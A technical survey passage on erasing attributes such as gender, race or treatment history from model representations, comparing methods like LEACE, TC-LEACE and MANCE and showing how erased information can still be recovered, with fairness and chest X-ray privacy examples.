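A short calculation shows why this can happen. Let r be the correlation between the two scores, each scaled to have a variance of 1. Suppose the log odds of "he" equal a times the stereotype score plus b times the factual score, plus terms uncorrelated with both. The covariance of the log odds with the factual score is then b + ra, where ra is the contribution from the stereotype score.

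The last layer computes the log odds linearly, so SPLINCE preserves this covariance on the data used to fit it. It also makes the covariance with the stereotype score zero. The new coefficients must therefore be

b′ = (b + ra) / (1 − r²)

a′ = −rb′

If a, b and r are positive, b′ is larger than b and a′ is negative. The factual score must now supply the covariance that stereotypes used to contribute. This would explain both the increased factual effect and the stereotype values just below 1. Erasure can therefore preserve a covariance while changing how the model uses a concept.

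The preserved covariance does not necessarily carry over to new occupations. In Llama 3 8B, the factual effect fell from 19.02 to 13.43. Estimation error may explain part of this drop, because only 219 occupations were available to fit a map in thousands of dimensions.

### Editing earlier layers

SPLINCE is less predictable when applied to several layers. In Llama 2 7B, the factual effect went from 15.71 before editing to 37.94 when Holstege and colleagues used SPLINCE on the last three layers, 15.09 on the last five and 78.17 on the last nine. LEACE also raised it, to 26.12, when they edited nine layers.

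Another test used Winobias, a dataset in which the model must identify which of two people a pronoun refers to. One prompt describes a mechanic who gives a clerk a present "because he won the lottery". Editing only the last layer with SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other erasers did in two of three Llama models, particularly when the correct answer went against a stereotype. But in Llama 2 7B, accuracy with SPLINCE declined as more layers were edited.

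Holstege and colleagues suspect that preserving the covariance with all 40 occupations in Winobias places too many constraints on the map. SPLINCE satisfies these constraints before it minimizes the displacement, so it can distort the representations badly. In a middle layer, the directions that covary with the final task may also differ from the ones the next layer uses. The researchers have no theory that predicts when preserving D will improve performance.

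Pont and Garth train a transformation that reduces interference between the unwanted concept and the task, then apply an existing eraser. This raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points at comparable leakage. If the transformation were linear and invertible, the eraser would still delete the same information, so a classifier refitted without a weight penalty could not improve this much. The improvement must therefore depend on a more flexible transformation or on how the classifier is fitted.

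### When erasure improves document comparisons

Removing a concept sometimes improves performance on the main task. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to erase the source or language of documents from the vectors that ten embedding models produce for whole texts, then tested whether documents about the same event or topic had become easier to match.

The table gives Recall@1, the share of searches in which the correct document came first.

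| Documents | Erased attribute | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries, German and French | Language | E5-base | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Swiss court summaries, German and Italian | Language | E5-large | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| US Supreme Court summaries, Oyez and Wikipedia | Source | E5-small | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| News articles, English and other languages | Language | E5-small | 0.32 | 0.55 |

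Grouping by topic also improved for congressional bills and newspaper articles. With the best model, the share of documents that belong to their cluster's main topic (purity) rose from 38% to 55%.

These tasks differ from occupation prediction because they compare vectors directly. A trained classifier can give language a weight near zero, but the similarity score adds up the products of all coordinates, including those for language. Suppose a language coordinate is 3 for German and −3 for French, and shared content adds 1 to the similarity. A German and a French summary of the same case then score −8, while two unrelated German summaries score 9. Erasure changes these scores to 1 and 0 by removing a large source of irrelevant variation, without adding any information about content.

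Fan and colleagues found larger improvements when the vectors' main direction of variation accounted for more of the total variance (a correlation of 0.79). In the German and French court summaries, this direction separated the two languages almost perfectly. But deleting the main direction was less reliable, and it severely damaged performance on other legal search tasks.

The association between the erased and retained attributes is probably weaker here too. In the paper's mathematical model, content is uncorrelated with source and language, so the between part of the covariance is zero. That assumption is plausible for the court summaries, many of which describe the same decisions in two languages, but less so for bills and newspapers, which may cover different topics. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that LEACE can distort the content if it depends on source or language.

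They also applied erasers fitted to one collection to unrelated legal and news benchmarks and found almost no change in performance, which shows that the edits did little general damage. But deleting one direction fitted to a different collection is similar to a random-subspace control, so this result can't rule out collateral removal. A stronger test would erase the source from a collection in which certain topics are more common in each source, then measure how well those topics can still be recognized on a balanced test set.

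Erasing information about the source did not improve matching for English news articles that came from dozens of sources, many with only a few articles each. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work on multilingual search, where erasing language with LEACE had mixed results. They suggest that matching a short query to a long document may benefit less from erasure than matching two documents of the same kind.

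## How the erased attribute can still be recovered

Linear guardedness makes the average representation the same for women and men, but the two groups can still differ in other ways. A nonlinear probe can use those differences to predict gender, and so can a linear classifier that takes another linear classifier's predictions as input.

### Equal means, different spread

Suppose that, after erasure, one coordinate is −1 or 1 for men and −2 or 2 for women, with all four values equally common. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression gives everyone the same score. But the square of the coordinate is 1 for men and 4 for women, so a probe that can use squares predicts everyone's gender correctly.

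Small differences in spread add up over many coordinates. Take 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for men and 1.2 for women. The square of a single coordinate predicts gender with only 54% accuracy, but the sum of all 100 squares reaches 90%.

Erasure can create nonlinear traces of gender when gender is correlated with occupation. In the worked example with noise, the value after erasure is on average slightly above zero for female nurses and slightly below it for male surgeons, but far below zero for the less common female surgeons and far above it for the less common male nurses. Women and men have the same mean and variance, but a probe that predicts "woman" when the value is between 0 and 1.38 or below −1.38 is right about 70% of the time. Matching the variances as well as the means would not have prevented this.

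### What nonlinear probes find after LEACE

Avitan and coauthors applied LEACE to representations from the middle layers of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They then trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to recover the erased attribute. The attributes were gender in *Bias in Bios*, whether a response was safe, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

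They also tried adding a second step, CovMatch, which deletes the two directions in which the two groups' spreads differ most. The table gives the probe's average accuracy over the 13 models.

| Erased attribute | Always guessing the larger class | After LEACE | After LEACE and CovMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |

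For sycophancy, differences in spread explain nearly everything that LEACE left behind. In Mistral 7B, CovMatch lowered the probe's accuracy from 92.0% to 55.1%, the same as guessing. Most of the gender information that LEACE left behind remained after CovMatch, so it must take other forms or lie in other directions.

*TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) had already found the same weakness in four older language models. After erasure with LEACE or R-LACE, logistic regression could no longer predict gender from the biographies, but a two-layer network still could.

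A nonlinear probe can miss an erased attribute that is still encoded, so its failure is weaker evidence than its success. For Gemma 3 12B, Avitan and coauthors' probe predicted gender no better than guessing would after LEACE, but reached 60.6% after CovMatch had deleted two more directions. Deleting directions can't add information, so the probe must have missed gender information that remained after LEACE.

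### Two linear classifiers in sequence

Suppose a company erases gender from its representations, fits a linear occupation classifier to them, and shares only the predicted occupations. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a second linear classifier could recover gender from those predictions.

They prove that it can't if there are only two occupations and the representation is guarded against a particular kind of linear classifier. This kind outputs one of only two probabilities, such as 0.8 and 0.2, depending on which side of a boundary a point lies. The proof has three steps:

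1. The occupation classifier answers "nurse" when a linear score is positive and "surgeon" otherwise.
2. The gender classifier receives only this answer, so it can assign one probability to nurses and another to surgeons.
3. Together, the two classifiers therefore output one of two probabilities depending on the sign of a linear score. This makes them a single linear classifier of the guarded kind, so they can't predict gender better than guarding allows.

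The restriction to two probabilities matters because LEACE does not guarantee this kind of guarding. In the picture of ten biographies, a cutoff at zero on the projected line still separates nurses from surgeons, and it predicts gender correctly for eight of the ten people.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version of this result based on accuracy. If women and men are equally common and no linear classifier predicts gender with more than 52% accuracy, the share of people labeled as nurses can differ by at most four percentage points between women and men. This bound holds however strongly gender and occupation are associated, but it requires a limit on accuracy, which equal means don't guarantee.

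### Why more than two classes can reveal everything

A linear classifier with several classes computes a score for each class that is linear in the representation, then predicts the class with the highest score. Choosing the highest score is a nonlinear operation.

Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate this with four equal-sized clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. Women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so their representations are linearly guarded. A linear classifier has four classes with the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). A woman at (1, 1) gets the scores 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier puts her in the first class. It also puts every other point in the class for its own quadrant.

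The second classifier receives the predicted class as four numbers, 1 for that class and 0 for the others. It gives positive weights to the first and third classes and negative weights to the other two, and recovers everyone's gender. None of the four original scores covaries with gender, so the leak comes entirely from choosing the highest score.

The general theorem covers any data that flat boundaries divide into single-gender regions. With enough classes, the predicted class can then reveal gender almost completely. Real representations may not divide this way, so Ravfogel and colleagues tested the result on BERT's representations of biographies after erasing gender with R-LACE.

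They trained two linear classifiers together. The first sorted biographies into 2 to 64 classes, and the second predicted gender from the class. Four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all the gender information. The classes were learned to reveal gender, so they did not correspond to occupations. The pair of classifiers is in effect a small neural network, so the experiment measures the worst case.

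The predictions of ordinary occupation classifiers leaked much less about gender than those of classifiers trained to leak it, a significant difference in tests on 15 randomly chosen pairs of occupations. An accurate classifier for all 28 occupations must leak some information about gender, because a person's true occupation predicts gender with 62% accuracy.

### New classifiers after adversarial training

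Before any of these theorems were proved, researchers had found that erased attributes could be recovered. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They trained each network against an adversarial probe to hide the author's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age. They balanced each attribute within both task classes, so the task label couldn't help predict the attribute.

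By the end of training, the adversarial probe's accuracy was close to chance (50%). Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same tweets. The table shows the new probe's accuracy.

| Task | Attribute | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
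| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training hid some of the information about race, but hardly any about gender or age. The new probe predicted race even more accurately from 166,000 tweets that the network had never processed (59.7% instead of 56.0%).

The gap is possible because the network and the adversarial probe change together. The network can satisfy the adversarial objective by encoding race in a way that the probe's current weights miss. A new probe, trained while the network stays fixed, can learn to detect that encoding. The tweets from which new probes consistently predicted race contained rarer words. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that these words appeared too seldom in training for the network to stop encoding race in them.

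Making the adversarial probe stronger only sometimes helped remove race. Using five adversarial probes at once reduced the new probe's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%. When the researchers made race correlate with sentiment, the new probe still predicted race with 60.6% accuracy after training with one adversarial probe. Enlarging the adversarial probe's hidden layer from 300 to 5,000 units raised that accuracy to 69.4%. The researchers tested the new probes on balanced tweets, so the probes could not reach these figures just by predicting sentiment.

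### Gender clusters in word embeddings

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two ways of removing gender bias from word embeddings. The first was the projection method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and the second trained new embeddings to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users could then drop.

One study set aside words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and scored every other word by its position along the direction from "she" to "he" in ordinary embeddings. It then tested whether debiased embeddings still revealed whether each word had been on the female or male side.

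| Test | Projection: before | Projection: after | Separate coordinate: before | Separate coordinate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Nonlinear classifier, tested on 4,000 words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The clustering algorithm received no gender labels, but its two clusters still largely matched the words' original bias. Removing one direction barely changes the distances between most pairs of words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". For occupation words, the correlation between original bias and the number of male-biased neighbors fell from 0.75 before projection to 0.61 after.

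Neither method achieved linear guardedness, so these results don't show that guardedness fails. The k-means clustering algorithm divides words into two clusters with a flat boundary, so its 92.5% accuracy means a linear classifier could also have recovered the bias. Removing the direction from "she" to "he" leaves some of C, the covariance with the bias label, because C points in a different direction.

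### What complete erasure would cost

If a representation is statistically independent of gender, no classifier can recover gender from it. But independence also limits how accurately the representation can predict attributes correlated with gender.

In the worked example, 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses. An occupation classifier that uses a representation independent of gender must label the same share, p, of women and men as nurses. It then mislabels at least |0.8 − p| of the women and |p − 0.2| of the men. These shares add up to at least 0.6, so its average error is at least 30%. Complete erasure would limit accuracy to 70%, compared with 80.2% after linear erasure and 97.7% before it. If 90% of women and 10% of men were nurses, the limit would be 60%.

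Jourdan and colleagues aim to reduce the accuracy of gender prediction to the level achievable from occupation alone, rather than to chance, because a representation that reveals occupation necessarily reveals that much about gender.

The association between gender and occupation in *Bias in Bios* is much weaker than the one in the worked example. Gender can be predicted from occupation with 62% accuracy. By a similar calculation, someone who knew every person's occupation could assign occupation labels that are independent of gender and still be right more than 80% of the time. Complete erasure could therefore, in principle, preserve most of the information about occupation.

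### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the whole distribution of representations the same for women and men. They use an orthogonal projection and choose in advance how many dimensions it keeps. Training then minimizes a distance between the two groups' projected representations, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

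Here x and x′ are the representations of two random women, y and y′ are those of two random men, and k is a similarity that is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart. The distance is large when representations are more similar within each gender than between genders. With this k, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The best results came from first removing gender with an orthogonal version of LEACE, because minimizing the distance alone did not reliably remove strong linear signals. The table shows how well nonlinear classifiers could then predict gender and occupation from BERT's representations of biographies.

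| Dimensions kept | Gender | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

The association between gender and occupation is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 80.0% to 54.1%. The projection also discards more than 90% of BERT's dimensions, and nothing in its training is designed to preserve information about occupation.

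Sentiment accuracy fell less for tweets in which race and sentiment were balanced. With only 15 dimensions left, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 57.2% on race, but only from 75.8% to 70.2% on sentiment. The lack of association probably helped, as did the network's earlier training on sentiment, which may have made sentiment easy to preserve in a few dimensions.

### Obliviator and MANCE

Some earlier nonlinear methods compute nonlinear features of the representation and then erase gender linearly from those features. This stops linear classifiers from predicting gender from the same features, but other classifiers can still recover it from nonlinear patterns in them. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* instead measures whether any smooth nonlinear function of the edited representation covaries with gender.

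In each round, Obliviator first trains a network to reduce this dependence on gender while preserving dependence on the original representation and, if labels are available, on occupation. It then finds functions of the result that covary strongly with the information to be kept but not with gender, and uses their values as input to the next round. Removing gender information gradually makes the training less likely to discard weak traces of occupation with it. The final representation can have a different number of dimensions from the original, so the frozen later layers of a language model can't always use it.

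MANCE, the method introduced by Avitan and coauthors, uses no occupation labels. It is based on the hypothesis that natural representations lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving a representation off this surface could damage many attributes at once. Each round of MANCE does the following:

1. Find the direction in which a nonlinear gender probe's prediction changes fastest.
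2. Keep only the part of it that lies along directions in which nearby natural representations vary.
3. Move the representation by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbors.

The method runs for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight. A version called MANCE++ applies LEACE and CovMatch first.

For gender in *Bias in Bios*, MANCE++ reduced the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe to chance in 12 of the 13 language models while lowering occupation accuracy by at most five points. Obliviator did not do this in any of them. A version of MANCE++ that took steps of similar average size but was not restricted to nearby directions left much more information about the three text attributes, which supports the hypothesis. The evidence for complete erasure is weaker because the Gemma result shows that this kind of probe can miss information. Avitan and coauthors also caution that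 their results are measurements with a fixed type of probe, not guarantees.

### Correlated attributes in photographs of faces

Avitan and coauthors measured how much correlation matters using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labeled attributes. They erased each attribute from the representations of CLIP, an image model, and checked the damage to two sets of control attributes: the five most correlated with the erased attribute and the five least correlated.

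When the label "male" was erased, for example, the most correlated controls included wearing lipstick (absolute correlation 0.80) and heavy makeup (0.68). The least correlated included narrow eyes and blurriness (both 0.02).

An attribute counts as within the limit if at least one step of the edit lowers the average accuracy on the five controls by no more than a set amount. This limits only damage, so an edit can meet it without erasing much. A stricter count also requires a new nonlinear probe's accuracy to be within half a point of the accuracy from always guessing the more common value. The table gives both counts for MANCE++, out of 40 attributes.

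| Largest allowed drop on the controls | Least correlated: within limit | Least correlated: also at chance | Most correlated: within limit | Most correlated: also at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39 | 35 | 19 | 15 |
| 3 points | 40 | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| 5 points | 40 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| 10 points | 40 | 40 | 40 | 36 |

With the least correlated controls, MANCE++ stayed within the one-point limit for 39 of the 40 attributes, and Obliviator did so for 15. With the most correlated controls, MANCE++ stayed within it for only 19 and Obliviator for 2.

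LEACE alone was enough to bring 16 of the 40 attributes to chance, including rare ones such as baldness, where always guessing "not bald" is hard to beat. The test sets were small, with 300 images each, so a one-point drop averaged over five controls is only 15 more wrong answers out of 1,500. The researchers used the test results to choose the best step of each edit, which makes methods with many steps look somewhat better than they would on new images.

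### Removing too much and too little at once

A single edit can damage correlated attributes and still leave its target recoverable. When Avitan and coauthors used LEACE to erase high cheekbones, accuracy on the five most correlated controls, such as smiling and an open mouth, fell by three to five points on average. A nonlinear probe still detected high cheekbones with accuracy 21.7 points above guessing.

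Both errors occur because LEACE uses only covariance to choose what to delete. Smiling covaries with the label for high cheekbones, so the deleted direction contains part of the evidence for smiling. Other features may reveal high cheekbones only through their spread or in combination with each other. LEACE doesn't change these features if they have no covariance with the label.

Further nonlinear editing can remove more of the target, but it can also do more damage to other attributes. For the label "male", MANCE++ reduced the probe to chance within the one-point limit when the controls were the attributes least correlated with it. With the most correlated controls, no step stayed within that limit. When the limit was raised to five points, the best step still left the probe 37.3 points above chance, the same as LEACE alone. A better method might do less damage, but being male and not wearing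 lipstick are strongly correlated, which limits how well any representation can hide one and still predict the other.

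## Erasing across the whole population or within each task group

A hospital that shares X-ray representations for detecting collapsed lungs expects the recipients to learn who has a collapsed lung. From the diagnosis alone, they can infer a lot about who has a chest tube, and no edit to the representation can change that. He et al. therefore argue that an eraser should remove only what the representation reveals about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals. LEACE is instead designed to make the tube unpredictable across all patients at once.

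### What the task label already reveals

In the X-ray data, 39% of the images with a pneumothorax show a chest tube, compared with 1% of the others, so the diagnosis alone helps predict the tube. Predicting it this way is called imputation. Conditional leakage is the information the representation adds about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

The AUROC for ranking images with a tube above those without one measures both. Let Z be the erased label and W the task label, as before. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of examples with W = 1 among those with Z = 1 and Z = 0, and let β = π₁ − π₀. A score based only on W then has an AUROC of

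1/2 + |β|/2

This is the imputation ceiling. A pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the ceiling is 0.886. In the worked example with noise, 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, so the ceiling is 0.8.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) called what the task label reveals about an attribute "fundamental leakage". They proved that a useful representation must reveal more than this about some attribute, provided that every input leaves some doubt about its task label. For example, if the representation doubles the accuracy of guessing the task label, it improves an attacker's accuracy in guessing some other attribute by about as much, even if the attacker already knows the task label.

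He and his coauthors avoid this impossibility by protecting one named attribute instead of all of them. This goal suits a release whose recipients may learn the task label, but not a hospital that wants to prevent anyone from inferring by any means that a patient has a chest tube. Stadler and colleagues also warn that fundamental leakage can itself be harmful.

### Why the two guarantees conflict

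Global guardedness is linear guardedness over the whole population. Within-group guardedness requires the same condition within each task group, so female and male nurses must have the same mean representation, and so must female and male surgeons.

Take a linear score for occupation whose average reveals nothing about gender beyond occupation. Nurses of both genders then average h₁, and surgeons of both genders average h₀. In the worked example, the averages by gender are

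women: 0.8h₁ + 0.2h₀

men: 0.2h₁ + 0.8h₀

A linear score's averages for women and men differ by 0.6(h₁ − h₀). Global guardedness requires these averages to be equal for every linear score, so h₁ must equal h₀, and nurses and surgeons then have the same average score.

In general, the difference is β(h₁ − h₀), so the argument holds whenever the labels are associated. A linear eraser can achieve both kinds of guardedness only by removing the linear signal for occupation. If it achieves global guardedness and keeps that signal, women and men must have different mean representations within at least one occupation.

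Stronger erasure doesn't solve this problem, even if it makes the representation fully independent of gender. Suppose a score computed from that representation is also independent of gender within each occupation. Repeating the calculation with the probability that the score falls in any given range, instead of its average, shows that this probability must be the same for nurses and surgeons, so the score contains no information about occupation. Even a perfect nonlinear eraser that targets gender across the whole population therefore leaves some information about gender within occupations in any representation that still helps predict occupation.

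A version of this conflict is well known in research on fair classification. Independence requires a classifier's scores to have the same distribution in both groups. Separation requires this only among people with the same true outcome. If the outcome is binary and more common in one group, a score can satisfy both only if it is unrelated to the outcome. The linear version, added by He and colleagues, concerns averages, so it applies to LEACE.

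The conflict is weaker with more than two occupations. If professors make up the same share of women as of men, a score that is high for professors and equally low for nurses and surgeons has the same average for women and men. The score also provides no information about gender beyond what occupation already provides. The theorem covers only binary labels, so it does not rule out such scores in *Bias in Bios*.

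The same conflict applies to SPLINCE. It achieves global guardedness while preserving the covariance with occupation, which keeps the mean representations of nurses and surgeons different. Some difference between women and men must therefore remain within an occupation.

Global erasure can leave conditional leakage even when gender and occupation are independent. Suppose both are evenly split, and the representation is a single bit, the exclusive or (XOR) of the two labels, which is 1 for male nurses and female surgeons and 0 for everyone else. Half of the women and half of the men have a 1, so the bit alone doesn't help predict gender. But anyone who also knows the person's occupation can determine their gender exactly from the bit.

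LEACE can also leave linear leakage in this situation. Without an association, C is a weighted average of the two within-occupation covariances, c₁ and c₀. If c₁ and c₀ point in different directions, deleting C can't remove both.

### Which comparisons lose accuracy

Suppose, after global erasure, nurses score d higher than surgeons of the same gender. The women's average is then the female surgeons' average plus π₁d, and the men's is the male surgeons' average plus π₀d. Global guardedness makes the two averages equal, so women must score βd lower than men in the same profession. In the worked example, d is 2 and this gap is 1.2.

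The shift cancels out when we compare a nurse with a surgeon of the same gender, but it matters when their genders differ, as the table for the worked example shows. Before erasure, the nurse and surgeon in every kind of pair are 2 apart on the occupation coordinate, which has an AUROC of 99.8%.

| Nurse and surgeon compared | Share of pairs | Average distance after LEACE | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
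| Woman and man | 64% | 0.8 | 83.4% |
| Same gender | 32% | 2.0 | 99.2% |
| Man and woman | 4% | 3.2 | Over 99.9% |

The pairs that fit the association lose accuracy, and they are always more common than the reverse pairs, which gain.

This gives a formula for the loss. Assume that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups, and let Δ be the distance between nurses and surgeons of the same gender, in standard deviations. With a positive β, the AUROC is

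Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) for pairs that fit the association

Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2) for the reverse pairs

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. As β approaches 1, the first expression falls to 0.5, which is chance. A more general version allows Δ to differ between women and men.

Anyone planning an erasure can estimate Δ from same-gender pairs in the unedited data and use it to predict the loss. In the worked example, this gives 87.1% for a female nurse and a male surgeon. The true figure is lower, at 83.4%, because the formula ignores the noise that the edit adds from the gender coordinate.

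### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which drops the global target and aims for within-group guardedness. It applies the LEACE formula to two numerical labels instead of one:

- T₁ is a nurse's gender label minus the share of women among nurses, and zero for surgeons.
- T₀ is a surgeon's gender label minus the share of women among surgeons, and zero for nurses.

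In the worked example, T₁ is 0.2 for a female nurse and −0.8 for a male nurse. Both labels average zero within each occupation, so they do not covary with occupation. Their covariances with the representation are multiples of c₁ and c₀ and do not include the between part that tilts C towards occupation. *LEACE* shows that its formula also gives the smallest edit for numerical labels, so TC-LEACE is the smallest affine edit that makes the gender means equal within each occupation, and it deletes at most two dimensions.

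In the example, c₁ and c₀ are both (0.32, 0), so TC-LEACE changes only the gender coordinate. It replaces that coordinate with 0.48 times the occupation coordinate, which makes the edit smaller but adds no information. A refitted classifier predicts occupation with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 80.2% after LEACE. Within an occupation, nothing in the representation distinguishes women from men.

The price is global guardedness. The occupation coordinate still predicts gender, since most nurses are women. After TC-LEACE, the representation's covariance with gender is

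(ρ₁ − ρ₀) × its covariance with occupation

where ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of women among nurses and surgeons. This is the covariance that occupation alone would produce. The guarantee is still only linear, so in other data a nonlinear attacker may find gender within an occupation.

Fitting TC-LEACE requires both labels for the same examples, but applying it requires neither. The closest earlier method needed a task label when applied. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, trained a network to transmit features of images and speech over a noisy channel, and fitted a separate LEACE projection for each task class. They refitted the projections every five epochs, because a network that is still learning can move the attribute into directions that an old projection doesn't remove. The receiver doesn't have the true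 class, so it predicts the class and then uses the projection for that class.

### Treatment history in chest X-rays

The main medical test used representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. He and colleagues fitted the erasers and the pneumothorax classifiers on one group of patients, trained attackers on another and tested everything on a third. They tried logistic regression and a small neural network as attackers and kept whichever did better on validation data. The conditional attacker also received the true diagnosis. All results in the table are AUROCs.

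| Test | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

LEACE reduced the linear classifier's accuracy by 0.176 and TC-LEACE reduced it by 0.042, about three quarters less. Conditional leakage was practically the same with both methods, so despite the larger loss in accuracy, the only additional information LEACE protected was what can be inferred from the diagnosis anyway.

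As the theory predicts, 73% of LEACE's loss came from comparing images with a tube to images without one. Before erasure, the linear classifier separated treated pneumothoraces (those with a tube) from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.886 for untreated pneumothoraces. LEACE reversed the order, lowering the AUROCs to 0.614 for treated and 0.808 for untreated. After TC-LEACE, they were 0.887 and 0.854.

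Pneumothorax classifiers are known to use tubes as a shortcut, so the untreated cases, which have no tubes, matter here. TC-LEACE scored 0.046 higher than LEACE on these images, an advantage it would not have had if it had only preserved the shortcut.

The choice hardly matters for a recipient who uses a neural network, which lost 0.021 after LEACE and 0.015 after TC-LEACE. Attackers using neural networks could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, about equally well after either edit. TC-LEACE therefore mainly helps recipients who use linear classifiers, and neither method is adequate if the hospital expects a determined attacker. He and colleagues suggest access restrictions or a nonlinear eraser with a conditional target, but they don't provide such an eraser.

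### Why two common audits missed the leakage

A common audit is to train a linear probe on the erased representations and check that it does no better than chance. On the data used to fit LEACE, the probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5, which LEACE guarantees mathematically. Passing this test is therefore no evidence that a linear probe would fail to recover the erased attribute in new patients, or among patients with the same diagnosis.

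Another audit compares an attacker who sees only the representation with someone who knows only the task label, in this case the diagnosis. After LEACE, the attacker scored 0.804, below the imputation ceiling of 0.886 set by the label alone, so the audit found no excess leakage. But a score below the ceiling doesn't show whether there is conditional leakage. Only a score above the ceiling would prove it, because no attacker can score that high if the representation reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis.

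When an image with a tube is paired with one without, the two share a diagnosis only about 20% of the time, so the attacker's overall AUROC depends mostly on comparisons across diagnoses, which LEACE damages. The worked example has the same problem. After LEACE, even the best nonlinear probe identifies gender less accurately than someone who knows only the person's occupation, yet men still score well above women within each occupation.

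An audit of this kind would also lead to the wrong choice of eraser. TC-LEACE would appear to leak more than LEACE (0.857 against 0.804), although an attacker who knows the diagnosis does equally well after either one.

Eid and colleagues relied on this comparison. With smiling as the task and gender as the erased attribute, their nonlinear attacker was right 54.8% of the time, below the 58.0% achievable from the smiling label alone. They concluded that the representation revealed no more about gender than the task prediction did. But against the same kind of network with no privacy mechanism, the attacker was right 56.9% of the time, so that network would have passed too. Their method erases gender within each class, so it may still leak little there, but showing this requires a test within each class.

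### When an edit adds conditional leakage

He and colleagues also tested orthogonalization, which other researchers had proposed for chest X-rays. The method regresses the representation on the erased label and subtracts the fitted part, so using it requires knowing whether each patient has a tube.

Orthogonalization can add gender information to a representation that did not contain it. Suppose a network records only occupation, as 1 or −1. Women average 0.6 and men −0.6, so orthogonalization moves every woman down by 0.6 and every man up by 0.6. The representations of a female nurse and a male nurse were identical before the edit but are 1.2 apart after it, so anyone who knows their occupation can tell their gender from the representations.

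On the X-rays, orthogonalization raised a neural network's AUROC for finding the tube among images with the same diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944. With BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, the AUROC rose from 0.803 to 0.946. EleutherAI, the research group that released LEACE, warns that a version of LEACE that uses each example's label in the same way removes the linear information about an attribute but can increase what nonlinear classifiers can extract.

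### One rare group of patients

Only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a pneumothorax. Each time the researchers fitted an eraser, they had about 100 of these X-rays, from which TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions.

Because of estimation error, part of the true difference between the means remains in new data. In d dimensions, after whitening, its squared length is roughly

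(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p))

where n is the number of fitting examples in the group and p is the share with a tube. This works out at about 8 for patients without a pneumothorax and 1.7 for those with one. An attacker who knew the direction of the remaining difference could reach an AUROC of about 0.98 in the rare group. Real attackers have to learn the direction from their own data, which here included only about two dozen such images. Logistic regression reached 0.651 in that group after TC-LEACE, slightly more than the 0.608 after LEACE.

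The researchers refitted both erasers on the representations to be released, to separate estimation error from leakage that LEACE can't prevent. The table shows how well logistic regression could then detect the tube.

| Patients | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Without pneumothorax | 0.564 | 0.502 |
| With pneumothorax | 0.530 | 0.483 |

TC-LEACE now left nothing that a linear attacker could use, while LEACE still left some usable information, as the theorem requires. A neural network detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE, a clear advantage for TC-LEACE that it lacked on new patients. A hospital could fit its eraser this way if it releases a fixed collection and has both labels for all of it.

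The rare group also weakens the test of conditional leakage. The validation sets contained only one to nine of these images, too few to choose the best conditional attacker by performance within diagnoses, so the researchers chose it by overall performance. As a result, for the two other models they tested, they sometimes chose logistic regression over a stronger neural network. For instance, after LEACE, the selected attackers averaged 0.648 on BiomedCLIP, but the neural network alone reached 0.731.

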